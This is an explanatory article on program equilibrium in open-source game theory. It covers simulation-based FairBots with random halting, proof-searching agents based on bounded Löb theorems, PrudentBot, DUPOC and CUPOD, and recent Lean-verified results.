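No real computer can run chains of unlimited length. Suppose a referee stops any program whose chain goes past 100 runs and counts this as defection. With ε = 0.05, each program then defects by accident 0.6 per cent of the time, and two FairBots earn 2.99 each instead of 3. With ε = 0.01, each defects by accident 37 per cent of the time and earns only 2.27. Keeping accidental defections below 1 per cent requires an ε of at least 0.045.

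Timers inside the programs cause similar failures. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if the simulation hasn't finished by then. BudgetBot may time out against an ε-grounded FairBot, although each would cooperate if its simulation showed the other cooperating. If this happens while FairBot is simulating BudgetBot, FairBot defects too.

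A reader of the post suggested limiting total computation by giving each program a supply of "gas", a number of steps that it can divide among the programs it runs. But a program that can check its own supply can tell a simulation from the real match. The 2011 organiser kept the time allowance secret because of this problem.

### Why two simulations per call are too many

A single simulation shows what one opponent does in one imaginary round. In a three-player game, a program may have to check two opponents. Even with two players, some strategies depend on more than one round. Grim trigger, for example, defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it has to check every earlier round.

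Suppose an ε-grounded program runs two simulations whenever it does not stop at once. Each call then produces 2(1 − ε) = 2 − 2ε new calls on average, or 1.9 for ε = 0.05, so calls multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues calculate how this affects halting. Let f be the probability that a call eventually returns an action. It does so if it stops at once or if both of its simulations return one, so

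f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and when ε is below one half, the smaller one is the probability that the program halts. With ε = 0.05, the program halts with a probability of only 5.3 per cent, barely more than the 5 per cent chance that the first program stops at once, and otherwise it never acts. At ε = 0.5 it halts with probability 1, but its average running time is infinite.

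In some games a program can avoid the problem by picking one opponent at random and copying it. Cooper and colleagues show this for a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in this game if ε is at most 1/3. A program can punish a defector only by defecting against everyone, so it doesn't matter who defected first.

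It does matter in another of their games, where player 1 punishes player 2 or player 3 by taking 3 points from one and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3, so player 1 can't tell whom to punish.

### Making all the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve the halting problem for these programs by treating random numbers as an input that one program can pass to another. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.87, 0.02. The program proceeds as follows:

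1. It looks for the first number below 0.05, which is the fourth. It therefore acts as if it were in round 4 of a repeated game.
2. To find out what happened in round 1, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the part of the list that starts with 0.02. They act at once.
3. For round 2, it runs them on the part that starts with 0.87. They find 0.02 in second place and look up round 1 in the same way.
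4. For round 3, it runs them on the part that starts with 0.31.
5. It then chooses the action that its repeated-game strategy prescribes after these three rounds.

All the simulations stop at the same number, so no branch can be more than three levels deep. A simulated program receives only the rest of the list. It cannot determine how many numbers the calling program removed, so it cannot determine whether its round is the real one.

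The programs still repeat a lot of work. In a two-player game with ε = 0.05, there are 19 earlier rounds on average. A program that has to look up 19 rounds and repeats every call causes about 1.2 billion program runs. Only 38 of the simulations are different, one for each player in each round, so programs that store and reuse results (memoization) need to run only those. For small ε, the average running time is infinite without memoization, even though the programs halt with probability 1. With memoization, it is finite and grows as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided that the strategies themselves run quickly.

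### Cooperation with a shared list

If all the programs receive the same list, they all simulate the same repeated game. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If the players can reach a set of average payoffs, possibly with a shared coin, and each player gets more than their minimax payoff, then some equilibrium of these programs produces those payoffs when ε is small enough. In Chicken, for example, the list can serve as the coin that decides who swerves. These programs do not need matching texts, unlike those in Tennenholtz's and Fortnow's folk theorems.

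The programs may also have private random numbers, which a player could use to make a simulation misleading. No general procedure can determine whether these numbers affect a program's output, so the simulating program checks only whether the other program reads them, and can punish any program that does.

Players can create a shared list themselves if each writes a random seed into their program and the programs combine the seeds, much as Fortnow's programs compare digits. But finite seeds can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a last possible round. A program that detected it was in that round could safely defect, because nobody could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that working through all the possible lists would take too much computation to be worthwhile for players, and they note that the possible gain approaches zero as the seeds get longer.

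The programs also need to agree on the random numbers and on ε. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but that their behaviour no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game and is harder to predict.

### What goes wrong with separate lists

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program can use only its own in its simulations. The simulations then show what its opponents would do with those numbers, but the real opponents use different ones. Two programs can therefore simulate different histories, one with a defection to punish and the other with only cooperation.

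This does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier is an example, because a player gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 for defecting. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that does not require shared randomness.

They use a game between three pirates to show that the theorem does not hold in general. The pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, everybody gets 9, whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Pirates 2 and 3 must therefore both hire lawyers to punish pirate 1.

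Suppose pirate 1's program uses its private numbers to defect three quarters of the time, and makes the same choice in every round that it simulates with a given list. Pirates 2 and 3 each see a defection with probability at most 3/4. Whether one of them sees it does not depend on what the other sees or on what pirate 1 really does. If each hires a lawyer after seeing a defection, the results are:

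| What happens | Probability | Pirate 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 defects and at most one other hires a lawyer | 21/64 | 14 |
| Both others hire lawyers | 36/64 | 9 |
| Pirate 1 cooperates and at most one other hires a lawyer | 7/64 | 10 |

Pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still earns about 10.66. The pirates therefore cannot sustain full cooperation, although it gives each of them more than the minimax payoff, which is at most 9.

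Cooper and colleagues prove that no other programs of this kind can sustain it either, if they only use the opponents' code by running it and always halt, whatever the opponents do. Simulation without shared randomness therefore cannot produce every equilibrium that text comparison can. It is still not known exactly which equilibria it can produce.

Simulating an opponent more than once can help if the opponent does not simulate anyone. In one of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money, and player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps all $6. Suppose player 1 sends the money only if player 2's program returns $4 in simulation. With a single simulation, player 2 can earn $2.25 on average by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If player 1 requires the program to return $4 in two independent simulations,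 player 2 earns $1.69 on average with the same strategy, and always returning $4 is the best reply.

### Idealised ways round the regress

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that runs the simulations for both players. Before the players act, it simulates their whole interaction and shows both the result. The simulated players have the same device, and each time somebody uses it, there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that it will not run another simulation. Both players see the same nested results, so their histories cannot conflict.

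They prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one and has the same folk theorem. With a 1 per cent chance of refusal, players who see the results of a simulation should think it 99 per cent likely that they are in a simulation themselves. Players gain from defecting only in the real game, so they have reason to cooperate. If the simulated players had no device of their own, any player who saw simulation results would know that they were real, and mutual defection would be the only equilibrium outcome.

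A reflective oracle is another imaginary device. It gives the probability that a program outputs a particular action, even if that program consults the same oracle. FairBot could then cooperate with whatever probability the oracle gives for its opponent. Two such FairBots must have equal probabilities of cooperating, p₁ = p₂, but any number from 0 to 1 satisfies this. If each also cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, the equations become

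p₁ = ε + (1 − ε)p₂ and p₂ = ε + (1 − ε)p₁,

and the only solution is that both cooperate with certainty. Here there is no chain for ε to end, but it still rules out mutual defection. No ordinary program can do the oracle's job, because no program can predict every opponent.

### A small charge for each simulation

In Oesterheld's note and in Cooper and colleagues' paper, payoffs depend only on the players' actions, so simulations are free. The figures below come from neither work. They are a calculation of what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if a player pays 0.001 for every simulation that the player's program causes, including nested ones. With ε = 0.05, two ε-grounded FairBots cause an average of 19 simulations each. The table lists the average payoff of the player who submits the program on the left:

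| Player's program | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2.981 | 2.999 | 0.949 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1.15 | 4 | 1 |

Two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. A player who switches to CooperateBot gets the same cooperation without being charged for simulations, earning 3 instead of 2.981. Switching is better for any positive charge. A player can also reduce the charge by raising ε, and CooperateBot is the program with ε = 1.

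But if one player submits CooperateBot, the other can earn 4 by submitting DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is DefectBot. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random among these three programs.

The players can do much better if they can choose a program at random. In one equilibrium, each submits FairBot with a probability of about 35 per cent, CooperateBot with 64 per cent and DefectBot with 0.8 per cent, and earns 2.977 on average. The players submit FairBot just often enough to make defection unprofitable, and DefectBot just often enough to make simulation worthwhile. A lower charge for simulation reduces the probability of DefectBot but does not change that of FairBot, which depends only on ε.

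This equilibrium holds only if the players are restricted to these three programs. Suppose a player can also submit a program that recognises CooperateBot by its text, defects against it, and cooperates with FairBot. That program earns almost 4 against CooperateBot and almost 3 against FairBot.

CliqueBot and Fortnow's programs avoid this problem by punishing any program that leaves out the text comparison. FairBot responds only to the opponent's action, so it can cooperate with differently written programs, but it also cooperates with programs that have stopped inspecting their opponents.

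### Why not defect against CooperateBot?

The obvious remedy is to defect against CooperateBot, so that players have to keep inspecting. Filan raised this in the interview because he thought it was sad that the program passes up the extra point it could get by defecting. He did not mention a charge for computation. Oesterheld replied that it is not obvious how bad this is, and that it is difficult to fix.

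He agreed that there is no reason to cooperate with an object that nobody designed strategically, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But a player who knows the theory might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot may then be inside a simulation run by the second program, which would not cooperate with it if it defected. Oesterheld considered such schemes unlikely in a tournament. He guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of the entries would fundamentally not work, and that entrants should therefore mostly try to exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally.

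To exploit an opponent safely, a program has to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A player in a repeated game can test this by defecting once, but in a program game played once, a program that ends up cooperating would have to work out how its opponent would respond to a defection that never happens. A programmer can add a rule to defect against any program that never looks at its opponent's code, but Oesterheld found such rules unsatisfying and compared them to a trick.

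Another option is to run the opponent against DefectBot and defect if it cooperates. This adds a second simulation to each call, which can bring back the branching problem. The test is also easy to evade. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that a program can identify its opponent, so it can detect a test against a simple program and behave differently in the real match. A player who wants to avoid running simulations can pass the test by submitting a program that defects if the opponent's text is DefectBot's and cooperates with everybody else.

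## Searching for a proof of bounded length

A program that looks for a proof about its opponent can avoid the chain of simulations that an ε-grounded FairBot has to stop at random. The FairBot that Barasz and colleagues studied looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects.

The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements such as "program A cooperates with program B" and even "this statement has a proof".

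If the axioms prove only true statements, this FairBot never cooperates with a defector. The outcome between two of these FairBots is less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code, as they do for two programs that copy each other.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □p means "p has a proof". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if the axioms prove □p → p ("if p has a proof, then p"), they also prove p.

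For some statements p, consistent axioms cannot prove □p → p, even though whatever has a proof should be true. When p is a false statement such as 0 = 1, □p → p amounts to the claim that the axioms are consistent. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this claim also prove 0 = 1, so consistent axioms cannot prove it, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

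1. By the second program's code, □A → B. By the first program's code, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore has a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the text of either program, so the two can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything provable from some common core that is strong enough for these steps. FairBot doesn't cooperate with defectors, so a player who switches to another program earns at most 3. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

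### Agents that nobody can run

If no proof exists, FairBot's search never ends. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat the players as logical formulas. Two members of the group wrote a program that uses the formulas to work out who cooperates with whom. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that the program is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of such agents. But it calculates what agents with unlimited time would do, and no agent actually searches for a proof.

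The first FairBot, written by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong), had a limit. His post *AI cooperation in practice* begins with a program that checks every proof up to size 3^^^^3, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. (3^^3 is already 7.6 trillion, and each further arrow produces a vastly larger number.) On a wiki page of the same title, Slepnev considered a program that looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. He argued that it returns 1. By the same reasoning, it would return 2 if that search came first.

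Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with a suitable limit on proof length, because logicians already knew bounded variants of Löb's theorem. But in 2022, Critch and colleagues still found it unclear whether existing results covered all of the agents Barasz and colleagues had studied. Critch (2016) had already supplied the theorem needed for FairBot, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

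### A limit of k characters

FairBot(k) searches all texts of at most k characters for a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot(k). It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search is finite, so the program always halts. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

With k = 10, the program defects even against CooperateBot, because ten characters are too few for any proof about a program's behavior. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough to prove what a program with a constant output does.

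If FairBot(k) finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, the opponent may defect, or it may cooperate but proving this takes more than k characters.

At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of FairBot(k) would do against each other, and gave them five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95 per cent guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect. The usual reason was that a proof would have to show that the other copy finds a proof that the first copy finds a proof, and so on, which no finite text could do. Others thought the question looked too circular for any short proof to settle.

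### Why the copies find a proof

For large k the guess is wrong. Let C be the statement that the two copies cooperate, and write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n characters". By the code, □ₖC → C. Now choose a limit g, well below k, and construct a sentence Ψ (psi) that is equivalent to

"If Ψ has a proof of at most g characters, then C."

Logicians can build such self-referring sentences by a technique closely related to quining. The argument then goes as follows:

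1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof of at most g characters. Checking that proof line by line, in writing, gives a proof that Ψ has such a proof. Together with Ψ itself, this proves C. If g is small enough compared with k, the whole text fits into k characters.
2. C then has a proof of at most k characters, so by the code both copies cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if Ψ has a proof of at most g characters, then C. That is what Ψ states, so these steps are a proof of Ψ.
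4. If this proof is itself no longer than g characters, the supposition in step 1 is true. C then has a proof of at most k characters. Both copies find one and cooperate.

Step 4 needs a short proof of Ψ. As k grows, the wording of steps 1 to 3 hardly changes, and the numbers in it get longer only slowly. For example, a trillion has 13 digits and its square has 25. The proof is therefore within the length limit when k is large enough.

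The argument uses only the fact that the programs cooperate if a short enough proof exists. It doesn't trace one copy's search inside the other's, so it doesn't create layers of nested proofs.

### The parametric bounded theorem

Critch's general result, the parametric bounded Löb theorem, applies to any statement p[k] about a whole number k. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k above some number k₁,

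if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k].

Here f is an increasing computable function. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k₂ such that the axioms prove p[k] for every k above k₂. For two copies of FairBot(k), p[k] is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k.

How fast f must grow depends on the length of the proof check written out in step 1. Critch bounds this length with a proof expansion function, e. For any proof of n characters, there is another proof, of at most e(n) characters, that verifies the first. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed e(c log k). The logarithm appears because writing the number k takes about log k characters.

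In the 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is a constant multiple of n, since software for real proof systems can check a proof in time proportional to its length. Then f only has to outgrow the logarithm of k, as FairBot's f(k) = k does. If a check were exponentially longer than the proof it checked, e(c log k) would be a power of k, and a limit of k characters might be too low for the theorem to apply.

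In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that unlimited computing power was not the cause of these agents' strange behaviour, since agents with limited computing power behave the same way.

### Opponents with long programs

A fixed limit causes trouble when the opponent's code is long. A proof about a program usually has to refer to its text, so a program of two million characters may be out of reach for FairBot(1,000,000) however simple its behaviour is. Critch therefore lets the limit grow with the opponent. His FairBot searches up to

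k + G(length of the opponent's code)

characters, where G is an increasing function.

He calls a program G-fair if the axioms prove that it cooperates whenever a proof of that length shows that the opponent cooperates with it. If G grows fast enough to leave room for writing and checking proofs about code of a given length, any two G-fair programs cooperate once the k of each is large enough, even if their texts and values of k differ.

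The definition doesn't restrict what a program does when there is no proof. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates. FairBot is G-fair and safe from exploitation.

The argument also works for programs that randomise. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, itself cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent if q is 0.95.

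### What the limit costs

The theorem guarantees that a threshold k₂ exists but does not give its value. Critch and colleagues list calculating concrete proof lengths among their open problems. They would like the program that predicts matches between unbounded agents to report how large k must be for each proof.

If one player's limit is too low, neither player cooperates. Suppose player 1's FairBot has an ample limit and player 2's has a limit of 100 characters. Player 2's program finds no proof within its limit, so it defects. There is then no proof that player 2's program cooperates, so player 1's program also defects, and both players earn 1.

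If an opponent cooperates unconditionally but its code is too tangled for FairBot to prove this within k characters, FairBot defects and earns 4, while the opponent earns 0. The failed search hurts only the opponent, so its programmer has a reason to write code whose cooperation is easy to prove. Critch and colleagues regard this reward for legible cooperation as one of FairBot's advantages, and ask under what conditions it would spread through a population of programs.

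The running time is a more serious obstacle. Their sample code tries every string of Python's 100 printable characters, shorter strings first, so each extra character multiplies the work by 100. At a billion strings per second, a full search takes this long:

| Limit on proof length | Strings to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 characters | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 8 characters | 10¹⁶ | 4 months |
| 10 characters | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
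| 20 characters | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²³ years |

If each string takes one step to check, Fortnow's discount of one trillionth per step would reduce the payoff by 63 per cent even for the six-character search. Ten characters are still too few to prove anything about CooperateBot. Nobody can run FairBot in this form at any useful value of k.

FairBot stops searching as soon as it finds a proof, so raising k does not slow it against an opponent whose cooperation has a short proof. Against a defector, it always searches to the limit. If the limit also grows with the length of the opponent's code, a defector's programmer can lengthen the search by padding the program. Each character of padding multiplies the number of strings to check by at least 100 if it raises the limit by at least one character.

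### Shorter routes to a proof

The theorem does not depend on the order in which the programs try candidate proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that both searches finish in a fraction of a second if they begin with the proof that two copies cooperate. This was their reply to Oesterheld's argument that simulation takes less computation than proof search.

Somebody must already have found the proof in order to put the right text first, which resembles the list of acceptable programs that Barasz and colleagues criticised in CliqueBot. But FairBot checks every proof before acting on it, whereas a list has to be right. A wrong suggestion wastes a little time but cannot lead FairBot to cooperate with a defector, so even the opponent could safely supply the proof. However, the proof's details depend on both programs, so a ready-made proof is less likely to fit the more freely programmers may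 vary their code.

Real theorem provers use rules of thumb to guide their search. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots written for such software could find the proof and cooperate on an ordinary computer. In 2022 they listed this as an open problem, along with the question of how far the two programs could differ.

A program can also search for a proof of something easier. Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Two copies cooperate for large k, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. But Oesterheld shows that CIMCIC needs no form of Löb's theorem against an ε-grounded FairBot. This FairBot either cooperates at once or copies CIMCIC's action, so the statement follows directly from FairBot's code.

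Critch's forum post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) changes the rule for cooperating. It relies on a lemma by James Payor: if the axioms prove □(□x → x) → x, they prove x. Let x be the statement that everybody in a group cooperates. Each program then cooperates if it can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. The whole proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, then so is "if □x, then x".
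2. □x → □(□x → x), because adding line 1 to a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by the programs' rule.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 has just been proved.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

No specially constructed sentence like Ψ appears. Critch counts about 18 lines in a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. If the number of characters also fell to a third, a brute-force search would only have to check the cube root of the original number of strings, though that could still be far too many.

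The lemma concerns proofs of any length. In the comments on the post, one commenter sketches a bounded version but says they had not yet worked out the exact lengths. Another proposes a program that tries longer and longer proofs, up to some limit. At each length i, it looks for a proof that the opponent would cooperate if the program's own cooperation had a proof only a fixed number of characters longer than i. The commenter claims that two such programs cooperate if both their limits are high enough, and otherwise defect.

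LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes a version for uncertain, probabilistic reasoning as a possibility.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a fault, because a CooperateBot may not be anything that deserves consideration. In their example, a person with a cold decides whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate with the virus by spreading it.

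Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects and earns 4. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass, and PrudentBot cooperates with them by the same circular argument as before.

The check against a third program is necessary for a program to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose the program's decision depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's action towards itself, and it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's cooperation is then provable, as CooperateBot's is, so the program cooperates with both.

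PrudentBot also needs stronger axioms for its second check. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires showing that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore let the second check use PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

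Such differences matter for other opponents too. For any program of this family that defects against DefectBot, Barasz and colleagues describe a cautious FairBot that relies on so many extra axioms of this kind that the two fail to cooperate. Unlimited time would not help, because no proof exists from the weaker axioms. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) objects that a small difference in axioms shouldn't decide whether two programs cooperate if the programmers trust both sets.

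Oesterheld found that the second check also prevents cooperation with the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. He restored cooperation by having PrudentBot require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability.

In 2022, Critch and colleagues still considered it an open problem whether PrudentBot works with a limit on proof length. The second check looks manageable. One could prove that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot by listing every text of up to k characters and showing that none is a proof, but the resulting proof would be enormous. The extra axiom in PA+1 makes the list unnecessary because it rules out all false proofs at once. Critch and colleagues thought existing methods might well be enough, but nobody had worked out the details.

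### Does PrudentBot keep players inspecting?

When reading code reduces a player's payoff, PrudentBot defects against players who avoid that loss by submitting CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would also make it harder for DefectBots to survive. They ask what would happen if PrudentBot's extra search reduced its own payoff, but do not calculate the result.

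As an illustration, suppose that each search costs 0.1 and that PrudentBot skips the second if the first fails. The player who submits the program on the left then earns:

| Player's program | Against PrudentBot | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| FairBot | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
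| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Against PrudentBot, a player can no longer skip inspection altogether, but does best to skip the second check and submit FairBot. The best reply to FairBot is again CooperateBot, and the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

When players can choose programs at random, there is an equilibrium in which they submit FairBot 87 per cent of the time, CooperateBot 10 per cent and PrudentBot 3 per cent, and earn 2.9 on average. The 3 per cent chance of meeting PrudentBot cancels what CooperateBot saves by not searching. Nobody submits DefectBot, which would earn only 1.3.

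The program described earlier that defects only against DefectBot's exact text upsets this equilibrium. It passes both of PrudentBot's checks, and its only computation is one comparison of texts, so it earns almost 3 against every program in the mixture. Once it becomes common, a player can earn 4 against it by submitting DefectBot with an extra space.

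## What a program does when its search fails

FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof of cooperation within its budget. Its author could have chosen the opposite default, just as a simulator's author chooses what happens after a timeout. Critch and colleagues compare the two choices, using programs that search every text of up to k characters for a proof about the opponent:

- DUPOC(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation", is the FairBot(k) described earlier.
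- CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

If the axioms prove only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector and CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. DUPOC's author therefore never earns 0, and CUPOD's author never earns 4. When k limits proofs to 10 characters, no proof fits, so CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot. When k is a billion, CUPOD can prove that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

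### Why the generous program defects against its copy

For large budgets, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, while two copies of DUPOC cooperate. This is surprising because CUPOD cooperates when its search fails, so it seems more likely than DUPOC to reach mutual cooperation.

Both results follow from Critch's bounded Löb theorem. By this theorem, if the axioms prove that a statement is true if it has a short enough proof, then such a proof exists for every large enough k.

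For two DUPOCs, the statement is that they cooperate. For CUPOD, the statement is that CUPOD(k) defects against its copy. If this has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD(k) finds the proof and defects, so the statement is true. By the theorem, both statements have such proofs when k is large.

The argument does not work for the default actions. CUPOD's code does not respond to a proof that its copy cooperates. Such a proof would lead to cooperation only by ruling out a proof of defection, and consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

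A program needs no proof to take its default action, so it searches for a reason to take the other one. When two copies of the same program play each other with large search budgets, that search succeeds, whichever action the other one is. Copies that defect by default therefore end up cooperating, and copies that cooperate by default end up defecting. Critch remarks in the blog post *osgt is weird* that the payoffs don't affect this result.

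More computation thus hurts two CUPODs. With a budget of ten characters they find no proof and earn 3 each, but with a large budget they earn 1 each. Neither case is an equilibrium, because a player can earn 4 by switching to DefectBot when the budget is small, and 3 by switching to CooperateBot when it is large.

Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, and they may start to defect once they open their records to each other. An organisation that expects to reveal its inner workings should therefore consider adopting a DUPOC-like policy first. This is an analogy, and they offer no evidence from real organisations.

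They also imagine two organisations with DUPOC-like policies that inspect each other and then sign a prediction that both will cooperate. Nobody can enforce the prediction, but each organisation's own policy makes it come true. The parallel would be closer if Löb's theorem had a proof that referred to itself without a specially constructed sentence like Ψ. Critch asked readers for such a proof in the forum post *Open technical problem*, and thought he could find one himself in about three months.

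### Three matches without an answer

Critch and colleagues could not work out what DUPOC and CUPOD do against each other, because they saw no self-fulfilling statement to which the theorem applies. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. If the programs were exact mirror images, they would have to take opposite actions, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them in the proof checker, so a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection.

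The other two open matches involve programs that try to prove how their own action would affect the opponent's. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". It cooperates with DUPOC for large k, but its match against CUPOD remained open. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. With large budgets, both programs defect when DIMCID meets CUPOD or a copy of itself. Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when it meets DUPOC.

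### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Duclaux and colleagues settled the match between DUPOC and CUPOD by choosing axioms that treat the two actions alike. They add a symbol for each action to Peano arithmetic, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, which they measure in symbols.

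1. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Exchanging the actions turns either statement into the other, so with equal budgets both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have found a proof of something false, namely that CUPOD cooperates.
3. Both searches therefore fail and both programs take their default actions. DUPOC defects and earns 4, while CUPOD cooperates and earns 0.

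The searches fail at every common budget k. Each program looks for a proof of a true statement, and a proof exists, but it is always longer than k. Raising the budget doesn't help, because it also makes the searches longer and their failure harder to prove.

The result confirms the conjecture only for axioms with this symmetry. It doesn't cover a proof system in which, for example, "cooperate" takes more symbols to write than "defect".

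Duclaux and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a programming language that verifies every step of a proof. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long. Readers don't need to trust the agents, because Lean rejects invalid proofs, but they do need to trust an existing library of logic and ten definitions that specify what counts as a program, a proof length or an outcome. Lean verifies theorems about what the programs would do without running their searches, which would take far too long.

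About 96,000 of the lines deal with how much work it takes to check one proof inside another. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the bounded Löb theorem but gives little guidance on practical budgets. Ignoring all constants, k permanently exceeds (log₂ k)¹⁶ only above about 3 × 10³², and nobody has calculated the actual threshold.

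### What became of the ten problems

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues report results on four of them:

| Problem | Result in Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself | None |
| Find out when a population containing DUPOCs comes to reward legible cooperation | Simulations of particular populations, but no general conditions |
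| DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, in their proof system |
| Run two DUPOCs on an ordinary computer | None |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | Reduced to unsolved questions about proof length |
| DUPOC against DIMCID | Both defect for large k |
| Track proof lengths throughout the logic of provability | None |
| Calculate the budget that each match requires | None |
| Build a PrudentBot with a limited budget | Built, but several of its matches are undecided |
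| Build a similar program for a game with three actions | None |

When k is large, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had set the match between these two programs as an easy exercise and mistakenly gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

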